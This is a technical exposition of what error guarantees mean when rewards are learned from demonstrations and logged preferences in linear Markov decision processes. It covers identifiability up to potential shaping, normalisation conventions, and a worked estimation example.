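# Learning rewards from demonstrations and logged preferences in linear Markov decision processes: what the error guarantees say

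## Linear MDPs, the two kinds of data and what an error bound measures

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. The designer normally supplies the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. For many tasks, such as driving politely or answering a question helpfully, no designer can write this function down, but there is often a record of people's behaviour. The record may contain demonstrations, which are the situations a person met and the actions that person took, or preferences, which are pairs of behaviours with a label for the one somebody liked better. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward from demonstrations. Preference-based reinforcement learning, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), estimates it from preferences.

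A reward learned from demonstrations or logged preferences is an estimate, and a policy that maximises it can go wrong wherever the estimate is wrong. If the rewards and the environment's dynamics are both linear in known features, theorists can prove limits on the error. But "the error" can mean at least four different quantities, and one can be tiny while another is large.

Economists began inferring rewards from behavior before computer scientists did. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the economists' approach, dynamic discrete choice, to McFadden (1973) and Rust (1987), and inverse reinforcement learning to Ng and Russell (2000). Abbeel and Ng followed in 2004 with apprenticeship learning, which aimed only to perform as well as the demonstrator, and Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning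 in 2008. Preference learning uses a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Christiano and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Most of the finite-sample theory for linear models is more recent than all of this work.

### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite horizon runs for H steps. At step h the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives the reward r_h(s,a) and moves to a next state s' with probability P_h(s'|s,a). A policy π is a rule for acting: it gives the probability π_h(a|s) of each action in each state at each step. By convention rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than H in total. (This is worth remembering when a bound comes out at, say, 0.5. That is a poor result if H = 1 and an excellent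 one if H = 100.)

Two functions describe how good a policy is. The value V_h(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end, for an agent that is in state s and follows the policy. The action value Q_h(s,a) is the same thing except that the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_s' P_h(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s')

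with V equal to zero after the last step. Theorists abbreviate the right-hand side as r + PV. An optimal policy takes, in each state, an action with the largest optimal Q, so anyone who knows the optimal Q knows how to act.

A table can hold Q when there are only a few states, but this approach fails when there are many. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites a known lower bound for the tabular case. Unless the problem has further structure to exploit, the reward that any algorithm forgoes while learning grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of states.

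### The linear MDP

The structure that theorists tend to try first, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, observe, is the linear MDP. It starts from a feature map φ, a known function that turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers. The assumption is that for each step there is an unknown vector θ_h, and for each next state s' an unknown vector μ_h(s'), such that

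r_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ_h and P_h(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ_h(s').

The payoff takes two lines. For any function V of the state,

r + PV = φ(s,a)·θ_h + Σ_s' φ(s,a)·μ_h(s') V(s')

= φ(s,a)·[θ_h + Σ_s' μ_h(s') V(s')].

The bracketed term, w_h, is a vector of d numbers that does not depend on s or a. So Q_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w_h for every policy, and Q has d parameters per step however many states there are. With a million states, ten actions and 50 features, 50 numbers per step replace a table of ten million.

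This derivation holds for any bounded function V, so it also covers the action values of an imperfect demonstrator. The learner never has to find μ_h, which has d entries for every state and so may have infinitely many. Jin and colleagues stress that in that case no algorithm could learn the full transition probabilities from finite data. Their algorithm estimates PV only for the value functions it uses.

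One way to picture the linear MDP assumption is to let the features be non-negative weights that add up to 1. Each weight then belongs to a fixed distribution over next states, and every action in every state leads to a blend of those d distributions. This fits a world with a few typical destinations, but it fits poorly when movement is local, because d must then be large. Lee and Oh (2024) prove in *Demystifying Linear MDPs and Novel Dynamics Aggregation Framework* that d must be at least S/U, rounded down, where S is the number of states and U is the largest number of states that any action can reach in one move.

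In a linear MDP, the matrix of transition probabilities, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state, has rank at most d. Suppose we pick rows one at a time, always choosing a row that reaches some state that no earlier pick reaches. Each new row is linearly independent of the earlier ones and covers at most U new columns, so we can pick at least S/U rows, which means d is at least S/U.

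In a gridworld where the agent moves to one of four neighbouring squares or stays put, U is 5, so the number of features, d, is at least a fifth of the number of states, S. If moves are deterministic, U is 1 and d is at least S, so using d instead of S gains nothing. For Go, Lee and Oh use figures of about 10^400 states and fewer than 361 reachable positions per move, which puts d above 10^397. The theorems still hold, but a bound in terms of d that is presented as independent of the number of states can depend on that number through d.

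Jin and colleagues concede that assuming linear transitions "could be strong in practice", but they have a reasonable defence. Suppose the analyst wants r + PV to be linear in φ whenever the next step's Q is linear, for all policies. They prove that, under mild conditions, this requires the transitions to be linear in φ. Weaker assumptions exist, but they can make planning much harder. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) proves such bounds for the case where only the optimal Q is linear.

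A much milder assumption is that the reward is linear and the transitions are arbitrary. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this assumption and calls it standard, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) also use it in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. It is enough for estimating θ from comparisons, because a comparison label depends only on the rewards of the two items, not on what happens afterwards. Learning from demonstrations can require stronger assumptions, because a demonstrator chooses an action partly for where it leads. With arbitrary transitions, the demonstrator's Q need not be linear in φ, so a method that fits a linear Q can fit the wrong model. This difference disappears when H = 1, as with a chatbot that gives a single response to a prompt, because there are no transitions.

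### The two datasets

A demonstration dataset holds n trajectories, each a list of states and actions s_1, a_1, ..., s_H, a_H. Unlike the data in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, it does not include the reward for each action.

A dataset of logged preferences contains n labeled pairs. In Zhu and colleagues' version, each record has either a state, two actions and a label for the preferred action, or two whole trajectories and a label for the preferred one. Analysts usually assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one item is the logistic function of its reward minus the other's. The analyst works with data already collected and cannot ask for more.

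Demonstrations need a model of the demonstrator as well. The simplest is that the demonstrator is optimal, which is what Lazzati and colleagues assume. But an optimal policy generally picks the same action every time it meets the same state, and people don't. The usual alternative is the soft-optimal policy. It maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives what follows. In a single state with action values Q(s,a), the best trade-off between value and entropy is

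π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b))

and the value of the state is V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)). This V feeds into r + PV one step earlier, as in the ordinary Bellman equation. Dividing Q by a constant inside the exponentials makes the demonstrator more or less careful. Kang sets the constant to 1, which fixes the units of the reward.

Under this rule, the demonstrator chooses better actions more often than worse ones and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. When two actions differ in value by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, 95% of the time. We can also use the rule to estimate differences in value from the demonstrator's choices. If a demonstrator in some state picks one action 80% of the time and another 20%, the values differ by log 4, or about 1.4. An optimal demonstrator's choices would show which action is better but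 not by how much.

Econometricians derive the same formula by assuming that the chooser is fully rational but sees, for each action, a random extra payoff that the analyst cannot see. If those payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution (a standard bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly the ones above. Kang proves that no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish the two explanations. Calling the demonstrator imperfect is therefore an interpretation, since a perfect demonstrator with private reasons would fit the data equally well.

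Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use the same formula for the choice probabilities but define the demonstrator's V as the average of Q under the policy, which leaves out the entropy term. They also let the demonstrator discount the future. The omitted term is at most the logarithm of the number of actions at each step, so the discrepancy is modest, but an analyst who applies one convention to data from the other will mistake the difference for reward.

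With demonstrations, there is also an extra step between the data and the reward. The demonstrated choices reveal Q, and subtracting the expected future value from Q gives the reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as an inverse problem in which errors in the estimated policy carry over into the reward, and much of its analysis aims to control this effect.

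### How much data bears on each direction

Two estimation methods do nearly all the work. Least squares applies when each record pairs a feature vector φ_i with a noisy number y_i whose expected value is φ_i·w. It picks the w that minimises the sum of (y_i − φ_i·w)², usually plus a small penalty λ‖w‖² that keeps the answer unique (ridge regression). The solution is Λ⁻¹ Σ φ_i y_i, where

Λ = Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ + λI.

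Maximum likelihood applies when the data are choices instead of numbers. It picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. For soft-optimal choices with linear Q, or Bradley-Terry labels with a linear reward, this is logistic regression. It has no closed-form solution, but standard software solves it reliably.

The sum in Λ is the data covariance matrix, which appears in nearly every bound in this area. Each term φ_i φ_iᵀ is a d-by-d matrix that encodes the direction of one record's feature vector. Suppose there are two features, with 1,000 records at φ = (1,0) and 10 at φ = (0,1), and each record includes a reading of the reward with noise of standard deviation 1. (Real demonstrations have no such readings, but the geometry is the same.) The data covariance matrix is then diagonal, with entries 1,000 and 10. Without the penalty, the standard error of the estimate's first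 coordinate is 1/√1000, about 0.03, and that of the second is 1/√10, about 0.32.

Because of this imbalance, the badly measured coordinate dominates the plain length of the error vector e = (e₁, e₂). The data-weighted norm, √(eᵀΛe), weights the squared error in each direction by the amount of data there. Here it equals √(1000e₁² + 10e₂²), so an error of 0.03 in the first coordinate contributes as much as an error of 0.3 in the second. With unit noise, the expected square of this norm is exactly d, however the data are split. Theorists like this norm because they can bound it without assuming anything about how well the dataset covers the feature space.

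The price appears when someone wants the reward of a particular state-action pair. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error at φ is at most

√(eᵀΛe) × √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

The second factor is small where data are plentiful and large where data are scarce. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples along φ. In the example, which has 1,010 records, this number is 1,000 for the common kind of record, 10 for the rare kind, and about 40 for an even blend of the two, φ = (½,½).

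With comparisons, the difference between the two feature vectors replaces φ. A feature with the same value on both sides of every pair cancels, so an error in its weight adds nothing to the data-weighted norm, however large the error is. More data of the same kind will not help. Zhu and colleagues divide the matrix by n, while *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Xiong, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses the plain sum. A bound that shrinks like 1/√n in the averaged version stays constant in the summed one, though both describe the same accuracy.

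### Four things a guarantee may bound

We can use the same dataset to choose between two actions in a one-step problem. The actions have features (1,0) and (0,1) and true rewards 0.5 and 0.4. Their estimated rewards are 0.53 and 0.70, which are too high by 0.03 and 0.30. Each overestimate is about one standard error, so neither is unusual.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
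| Parameter error | Length of the difference between estimated and true θ | 0.30 plain, 1.34 data-weighted |
| Reward error at each state-action pair | Absolute difference between estimated and true reward there | 0.03 and 0.30 |
| Reward error averaged over the data | Root mean square over the 1,010 records | 0.04 |
| Suboptimality | True value of the best policy minus true value of the chosen one | 0.10 |

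The agent picks the wrong action even though the average error is only 0.04. The ten records where the estimate is bad barely affect the average, but the error there happens to make the wrong action look better. If the true rewards were 0.8 and 0.2 and the errors stayed the same, the estimates would be 0.83 and 0.50, the agent would pick correctly, and suboptimality would be zero. Every other row of the table would stay the same.

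Zhu and colleagues prove that a reward estimate can have a small error on the data and still produce a poor policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, they bound the data-weighted parameter error of maximum likelihood by C√((d + log(1/δ))/n), which goes to zero as n grows. They then construct problems in which the policy that maximizes reward under the same estimate has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. They address this with pessimism, judging each policy by a lower confidence bound, which works if the data cover what a good policy would do.

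Li and colleagues prove three of the four kinds of guarantee for demonstrations. The first is that the error in the demonstrator's action values is small on average over the recorded states. The second bounds the error in the recovered reward at every state-action pair. This bound includes the factor √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), so it is loose wherever the demonstrator seldom went. The third bounds suboptimality and again requires pessimism.

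A good policy does not require a small reward error, either. Adding 0.2 to every reward changes the parameters but not the ranking of policies. The same is true of potential shaping, which changes the reward using a function of the state. An analyst who only wants a policy can ignore such errors, but they matter to someone who wants to know what the demonstrator cared about or to reuse the reward in a new environment.

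*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves rates of order 1/n for linear reward classes, compared with the 1/√n of Zhu and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from measuring error in different units. One of the quantities the 2026 paper bounds is a Kullback-Leibler divergence between distributions of trajectories, which behaves like a squared distance, so a divergence of order 1/n corresponds to a distance of order 1/√n.

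### "With probability at least 1 − δ"

The dataset is a random draw, and an unlucky draw can mislead any estimator. Guarantees therefore come with a failure probability δ. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the datasets that the same process could have produced yield an estimate within the bound. Nobody can tell from the dataset itself whether it is one of the exceptions. Reducing δ widens the bound only slightly, because δ enters through a logarithm. With d = 100, moving from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.0001 widens the bound of Zhu and colleagues by about 3%. But δ accounts only for bad luck in sampling. If the labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, or the reward is not linear in φ, the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

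Sample complexity is the amount of data that suffices for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and it comes from solving the error bound for n. If the error shrinks like √(d/n), n must be of order d/ε², so halving the error takes four times the data. This dependence on ε is typical, and *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) obtains it in linear MDPs for a wider class of objectives than total reward. The other factors vary much more. For an agent that explores a linear MDP and does observe its rewards, Jin and colleagues give a bound on the order of d³H⁴/ε² samples, so doubling the horizon H multiplies the requirement by 16. With d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 1, the formula gives ten million samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is a worst-case bound, more useful for seeing what makes a problem harder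 than for planning data collection.

In inverse reinforcement learning, Lazzati and colleagues let the learner explore the environment as well as read the demonstrations. They define sample complexity as a pair of numbers, the number of samples from the demonstrator and the number of episodes of exploration. Demonstrations can be much harder to obtain than episodes, since a simulator may supply episodes with little effort while every demonstration takes an expert's time.

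## What demonstrations and comparisons can reveal about a reward

More data reduces an estimation error only if the data carry information about it. Suppose there is no sampling error, so the analyst knows the demonstrator's exact choice probabilities in every state, or the exact probability that a person prefers any trajectory to any other. Some rewards will still fit equally well, and selecting one of them requires a convention.

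### When two rewards produce the same behaviour

A commuter chooses between the train, which arrives early half the time, and walking, which always gets them there late. Under one reward function, all rewards are 0. Under another, arriving early has reward 1, taking the train has reward −0.5, and everything else has reward 0. The expected total reward for taking the train is then −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0, the same as for walking, so a soft-optimal commuter takes the train half the time under either reward function. Even after years of observation, we could not tell whether the commuter dislikes trains and likes being early, or doesn't care about either.

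The general rule comes from the formula for the soft-optimal policy. Taking logarithms gives

log π_h(a|s) = Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s) = r_h(s,a) + E[V_{h+1}(s') | s,a] − V_h(s).

Now let a second reward r', with soft values V', produce the same policy. The left-hand sides agree, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves

r'_h(s,a) − r_h(s,a) = c_h(s) − E[c_{h+1}(s') | s,a], where c_h = V'_h − V_h.

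Both values are zero after the last step, so c_{H+1} = 0. Conversely, if two rewards differ in this way, working backwards from the last step shows that Q'_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,a) + c_h(s). The added term does not depend on the action, so the choice probabilities are the same under both rewards.

This change of reward is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It adds c to the reward when the agent arrives in a state and subtracts the expected value of c from the reward for the action before. In the commuter's case, c is 1 for being early and 0 otherwise, and the 0.5 subtracted for taking the train is the expected value of c.

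Kang gives the version for infinite-horizon discounted problems and credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who proved it explicitly for entropy-regularised MDPs in 2021. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the finite-horizon version used here, including for continuous states and actions. The "only if" half requires a soft-optimal demonstrator, because many more rewards are consistent with an exactly optimal one.

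Shaping adds the same amount, the average of c_1 over starting states, to every policy's expected total reward, so the ranking of policies and the suboptimality of each policy stay the same.

How much of the reward does this leave undetermined? With S states, A actions and H steps, a table of rewards has HSA entries, and c has HS. Different choices of c always change the reward differently, so demonstrations determine HS(A − 1) dimensions. That equals the number of free probabilities in the policy, as it should. With two states, two actions and two steps, the table has eight entries and demonstrations fix four dimensions. (This count assumes that every state can occur at every step. Demonstrations say nothing about the reward in a state that nobody can reach.)

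### What linearity removes

In a linear MDP both rewards have the form φ(s,a)·θ_h, so their difference is φ(s,a)·Δ_h for some vector Δ_h. The expected value of c_{h+1} is linear in φ too, because the transitions are. Rearranging the shaping equation gives

c_h(s) = φ(s,a)·[Δ_h + Σ_s' μ_h(s') c_{h+1}(s')].

The left side does not depend on the action, and the right side is a linear combination of the features. Shaping can therefore use a function of the state only if it equals a linear combination of the features with the same weights for every state and action. Any such function can be used, because we can solve the equation for Δ_h.

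Let k be the number of linearly independent functions of this kind, and suppose that no feature is redundant. Demonstrations then leave k of the d dimensions undetermined at each step, so they determine H(d − k) dimensions in total.

The number k is never zero in a linear MDP with at least one transition. Write μ_h(S) for the sum of μ_h(s') over all next states. Probabilities sum to 1, so

φ(s,a)·μ_h(S) = Σ_s' P_h(s'|s,a) = 1

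for every state and action. The weighting w = μ_h(S) reproduces the constant function, and adding any multiple of w to θ_h raises all rewards at step h equally. No demonstrator reacts to that. At best, then, demonstrations determine H(d − 1) dimensions.

We can check the formula on the small table. If each of the four state-action pairs has its own feature, then d = 4. Every function of the state is then a combination of features, so k = 2 and H(d − k) = 2 × (4 − 2) = 4, as before.

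A coarser feature map behaves differently. Keep the two states, x and y, but use two features, with these vectors:

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| y | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |

If a weighting (w₁, w₂) gives both actions in x the same value, then w₁ = w₂ and the weighting is a constant. So k = 1, and demonstrations determine one of the two parameters at each step. Shaping can no longer reward being in x and not in y. With 50 features and no state-only combination apart from the constant, demonstrations would determine 49 of the 50 parameters. This improvement depends on the assumption that the reward is linear.

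Features that describe only the state increase k. If one feature records whether it is raining, and the demonstrator's action doesn't affect its current value, demonstrations can't identify the feature's weight at that step. The analyst can change the weight and offset the change at the previous step by adjusting each action's reward according to how likely that action is to lead to rain.

This trick works only with a separate θ_h for each step. *Fast Rates* uses a single θ for all steps, a stronger assumption that makes more of the reward identifiable. At the last step no future remains, so choices there reveal differences in immediate reward. Earlier choices depend on both immediate and future reward, but the analyst already knows part of this from the last step. If the commuter could take a train again at the second step, that choice would reveal the cost of trains, and the first choice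 would then reveal the value of being early. The constant remains unidentifiable even with a shared θ, because a bonus of 1 at every step adds H to every trajectory's total reward.

*Fast Rates* also gives a test for the single-θ case, using the Hessian of the demonstrator's optimal soft value (its matrix of second derivatives with respect to θ). A change of θ leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged exactly when the Hessian maps that change to zero, meaning the change is in the Hessian's kernel.

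Up to a constant, the Hessian is a sum over steps of the expected value of A Aᵀ, where A is a vector with one entry per feature. Each entry is how much more of that feature the demonstrator can expect to accumulate after the chosen action than on average from that state. A direction is in the Hessian's kernel when the corresponding reward never makes one action better than another.

The paper proves that the kernel is the same at every θ, so an analyst can run the test at θ = 0, where the soft-optimal policy picks actions uniformly at random. The analyst can compute the matrix there in a simulator before collecting any demonstrations. In the two-feature example with H = 1, each state contributes a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which sends the constant direction (1, 1) to zero.

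The paper's main theorem requires the Hessian to be strictly positive in every direction. In linear MDPs, the constant direction violates this assumption whenever φ is the same at every step. This is a minor problem because, according to the paper, the analysis extends to parameters with the kernel factored out. However, the guarantee then covers θ only up to the kernel.

### What comparisons add

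A person comparing trajectories judges what actually happened, not what an action would lead to on average. In one of the commuter's trajectories the train was early, and in another it was late. Under the reward where nothing matters, both have a return (total reward) of 0, and people split evenly between them. Under the other reward, the returns are 0.5 and −0.5, and 73% of people prefer the early train under the Bradley-Terry model. Comparing this one pair therefore separates the two rewards, which demonstrations could not do.

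To see when this happens, add up the effect of shaping along a trajectory. Most terms cancel, and the realised return changes by

c_1(s_1) + Σ_{h=1}^{H−1} (c_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − E[c_{h+1}(s') | s_h, a_h]).

The sum measures luck, or how much better the next state turned out than the action led one to expect. It averages to zero, so a demonstrator who plans ahead ignores it, but someone comparing finished trajectories does not. If transitions are deterministic, the sum is zero and only c_1(s_1) remains. For example, if the train were always early, the advance charge would rise to 1, taking the train would return −1 + 1 = 0, and no one could tell the two rewards apart by comparing trajectories.

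The only reward changes that comparisons cannot reveal are those that add the same amount to both trajectories in every pair. Such a change must be a form of shaping in which c takes the same value at all the states that a single action can lead to. When random transitions connect all the states (for example, because any action can lead to any state), c must be constant from the second step on. At the first step, c_1 cancels if both trajectories in every pair start in the same state, but it must also be constant if the data compare trajectories from different starting states.

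A constant added to the reward at step h always cancels when two trajectories of equal length are compared, because it is added once to each trajectory's total. The table gives the number of reward dimensions that unlimited data determine, with the count for the eight-entry example in brackets. "Random" means that random transitions connect all the states.

| Data | Random transitions | Deterministic transitions |
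|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, dynamics known | H(d − k) (4) | H(d − k) (4) |
| Comparisons, same starting state in each pair | H(d − 1) − (k − 1) (5) | H(d − k) (4) |
| Comparisons across starting states | H(d − 1) (6) | H(d − k) + k − 1 (5) |

If constants are the only functions of the state alone that the features can express, then k = 1 and all six formulas give H(d − 1), so demonstrations and comparisons determine exactly the same things about the reward. Comparisons have an advantage only when the features can also express non-constant functions of the state. Because every change to the reward that comparisons miss is a form of shaping, adding demonstrations to an unlimited and complete set of comparisons reveals nothing more about the reward. Demonstrations may still help when data are scarce.

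For a chatbot that gives a single response (H = 1), comparing two responses to the same prompt reveals the reward up to a function of the prompt. Watching a soft-optimal writer choose responses would reveal the same thing. Because there are no transitions, the span of the features need not contain a constant, so k can be zero. When it is, the comparisons determine every parameter.

These results broadly agree with *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which covers discounted, infinite-horizon problems and lets the reward depend on the next state as well. In that setting, a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change: potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states while keeping its expected value fixed. Comparisons of whole trajectories rule out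 the second kind and allow only shaping whose potential is the same at every starting state.

According to an appendix, soft-optimal policies and trajectory comparisons leave the same ambiguity if the reward depends only on state and action. The table supports this when transitions are deterministic and the compared trajectories start in the same state. The claim fails for random transitions, as the commuter example shows, because both of the commuter's rewards depend only on state and action. The mistake seems to come from requiring shaping and the movement of reward between next states to each preserve this form separately. Shaping can make the reward depend on the next state, and moving reward between next states can then remove that dependence, so the combined change can preserve the form even when neither change does so alone.

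When trajectories can differ in length, adding 1 to the reward at every step favours the longer one, so comparisons can reveal a constant added to the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of fragments of every length completely determine the reward of every possible transition. Their proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, and calculates the transition's reward from the odds that the labeller prefers it. The labeller therefore has to say whether a moment of behaviour is better than nothing, and it isn't obvious that people's answers would mean what they are taken to mean in the model. The paper leaves open what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

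### Scale and the known-noise assumption

So far we have assumed that the amount of noise in people's choices is known. Suppose instead that it is unknown, and let β measure how reliably a person picks the better option, so that choice probabilities depend on β times the value. Doubling the reward and halving β leaves these probabilities unchanged for both demonstrations and comparisons, so behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward, up to the ambiguities above. Kang assumes β = 1, and Skalse and colleagues treat β as known.

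If the analyst assumes β = 1 and the true value is 2, the recovered reward is twice as large as the true one. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it does affect any statement about size, such as a suboptimality of 0.1. It also matters when the designer adds the recovered reward to another quantity, such as a cost in dollars.

Perfectly reliable labels would reveal less than noisy ones, because they give only the order of the returns. Suppose the early train has a return of 1, the late train has a return of 0, and walking lies in between. If someone who chooses the train is equally likely to get either one, that choice is worth 0.5 on average. Walking is then the better choice if it is worth 0.6 but not if it is worth 0.4, yet perfectly reliable labels would be the same in both cases. Noisy labels distinguish the two, since a preference of 60% indicates a smaller gap in return than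 one of 90%. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise. Many other kinds of mistake carry no information about the size of the gap.

One way to avoid relying on noise is to ask people to compare gambles, such as a 50% chance of an early train against a guaranteed walk. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete set of error-free comparisons between gambles over trajectories determines the reward up to a positive scale factor and shaping that is equal across starting states. The choices then determine the relative sizes of the gaps.

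### Choosing one reward from the set

Software has to return one reward function, so analysts add a condition that picks one. The usual choice in econometrics is an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward the analyst sets to zero. Kang's example is Rust's 1987 study of bus engines, where the anchor is replacing the engine and the payoff of replacement is taken as given.

The rest of the reward then follows. At the anchor action a_s, the formula for log π loses its reward term, and rearranging gives

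V_h(s) = E[V_{h+1}(s') | s, a_s] − log π_h(a_s|s).

Starting from V_{H+1} = 0, the analyst computes V one step at a time, going backwards. The reward of every other action is then

r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) + log π_h(a|s) − E[V_{h+1}(s') | s,a].

Setting the commuter's rewards for walking and for the only second-step action to zero makes every other reward zero too. These rewards correctly describe the commuter's behaviour, but anyone who reads them as preferences will be misled if the commuter actually likes being early and dislikes trains.

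Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction". This is correct for tabular rewards, because every reward has exactly one shaped version that satisfies the anchor, but it can be wrong for linear rewards. In the two-feature example, anchoring action a requires θ₁ = 0 in state x and ½(θ₁ + θ₂) = 0 in state y, so imposing the anchor within the linear model rules out every reward except θ = 0. The anchored reward still exists, but it is not linear in the features.

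A related condition requires the expected reward of a known policy, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random, to be zero. If this must hold in every state, the condition generalises the anchor action and has the same problem. Requiring it only on average over the states the policy visits at each step gives one equation per step. When the reward is ambiguous only by a constant at each step, these equations are exactly enough to determine the constants, and every linear reward can meet the condition after a shift.

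Another convention requires the entries of θ to sum to zero. It works well when the features are weights that add up to 1, because the constant direction w is then (1, ..., 1) and the condition removes it. In general, it works only if the entries of w do not sum to zero. If two features always satisfy φ₁ − φ₂ = 1, then w = (1, −1), and the condition rules out every reward except the constants. The condition can also exclude valid rewards when there is no ambiguity to remove. In a one-step problem with features for helpfulness and brevity, comparisons may determine both weights, and the condition would exclude the reward of anyone who values both.

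Another remedy is to collect behaviour in several environments, which adds information instead of a convention. Skalse and colleagues credit Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch with observing that this reduces the ambiguity. Suppose the commuter keeps the same reward but moves to a city where the train is always early. A commuter with no preferences still takes the train 50% of the time, but one who values being early at 1 and dislikes the train by 0.5 now gains 0.5 from taking it, and does so 62% of the time.

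The second environment helps because shaping depends on the transition probabilities. The advance charge for the train would have to be 0.5 in one city and 1 in the other, and a single reward can't include both charges. In general, shaping remains possible at a step if the expected value of c changes by the same amount between environments for every action in a state. Environments that differ only slightly, or in ways the demonstrator's actions don't influence, therefore add little. If they differ enough to force c to be constant from the second step on, demonstrations leave the same ambiguity as comparisons with a common starting state under random transitions: a constant at each later step, and at the first step any function of the starting state that the features can express.

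## Estimating the reward from demonstrations through the demonstrator's action values

Exact choice probabilities would determine the reward up to shaping, but a finite dataset gives only estimates, and turning those estimates into a reward can magnify their errors. Li and colleagues propose a method with three steps, two of which are ordinary regressions. Their bound on the reward error at each state-action pair includes a factor of e^H. Part of that factor reflects a shortage of information in the data, and the rest comes from the proof and a modelling assumption.

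### From choice probabilities to action values

In Rust's 1987 method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, the analyst guesses a reward, solves the whole decision problem for it, computes how probable the recorded choices would be, then adjusts the guess and repeats these steps. According to Rawat and Rust, evaluating a single policy exactly takes on the order of S³ operations for S states, or about a trillion operations for 10,000 states.

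In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to run the model backwards. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, credit them with showing that choice probabilities determine the differences between action values. For a soft-optimal demonstrator the relation is

Q_h(s,a) − Q_h(s,b) = log π_h(a|s) − log π_h(b|s).

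Hotz and Miller used these differences to estimate reward parameters without solving the decision problem again for each guess. The analyst still has to estimate the choice probabilities and then separate each action's immediate reward from its future value. Counting choices works when there are few states. Li and colleagues instead use regressions on the feature map φ, which also work when most states appear in the data once or never.

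### Two regressions and an average

Li and colleagues keep the soft-optimal choice rule, with Q_h = r_h + γPV_{h+1}, where V_{h+1} is the average of Q_{h+1} under the demonstrator's policy. The analyst has to know the discount factor γ, which ranges from 0, where the demonstrator considers only the immediate reward, to 1, where future rewards count in full. Because choices reveal only differences in Q, they also assume that one action, a₀, has Q = 0 in every state.

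The method works backwards from the last step to the first:

1. Fit the action values by logistic regression of the recorded actions on the features. The estimate θ̂_h maximises Σ_i [φ(s_i,a_i)·θ − log Σ_b exp(φ(s_i,b)·θ)], and Q̂_h = φ·θ̂_h.
2. Compute the fitted choice probabilities π̂_h from Q̂_h, and average: V̂_h(s) = Σ_a π̂_h(a|s) Q̂_h(s,a).
3. For each record, compute y_i = Q̂_h(s_i,a_i) − γV̂_{h+1}(s'_i), where s'_i is the next state. A ridge regression of y_i on φ(s_i,a_i) gives the reward parameters ŵ_h, and r̂_h = φ·ŵ_h.

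Suppose a player can continue or quit in each round of a two-round quiz. Quitting ends the quiz with a reward of 0, so it can serve as a₀. The second round is easy or hard with equal probability. The player continues 75% of the time in round one, 70% of the time in an easy second round and 50% of the time in a hard one, and γ is 1. In round two, continuing has an action value of log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 if the round is easy and 0 if it is hard. Averaging over the player's choices gives the easy and hard rounds values of 0.59 and 0, so the expected value of reaching round two is 0.30. Continuing in round one has an action value of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, and subtracting 0.30 gives an immediate reward of 0.80.

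This answer depends heavily on the definition of V. Kang uses the soft value, which includes the entropy bonus. With that definition, the two possible second rounds are worth 1.20 and 0.69, the expected future value is 0.95, and the same behaviour implies a reward of only 0.15 for continuing in round one.

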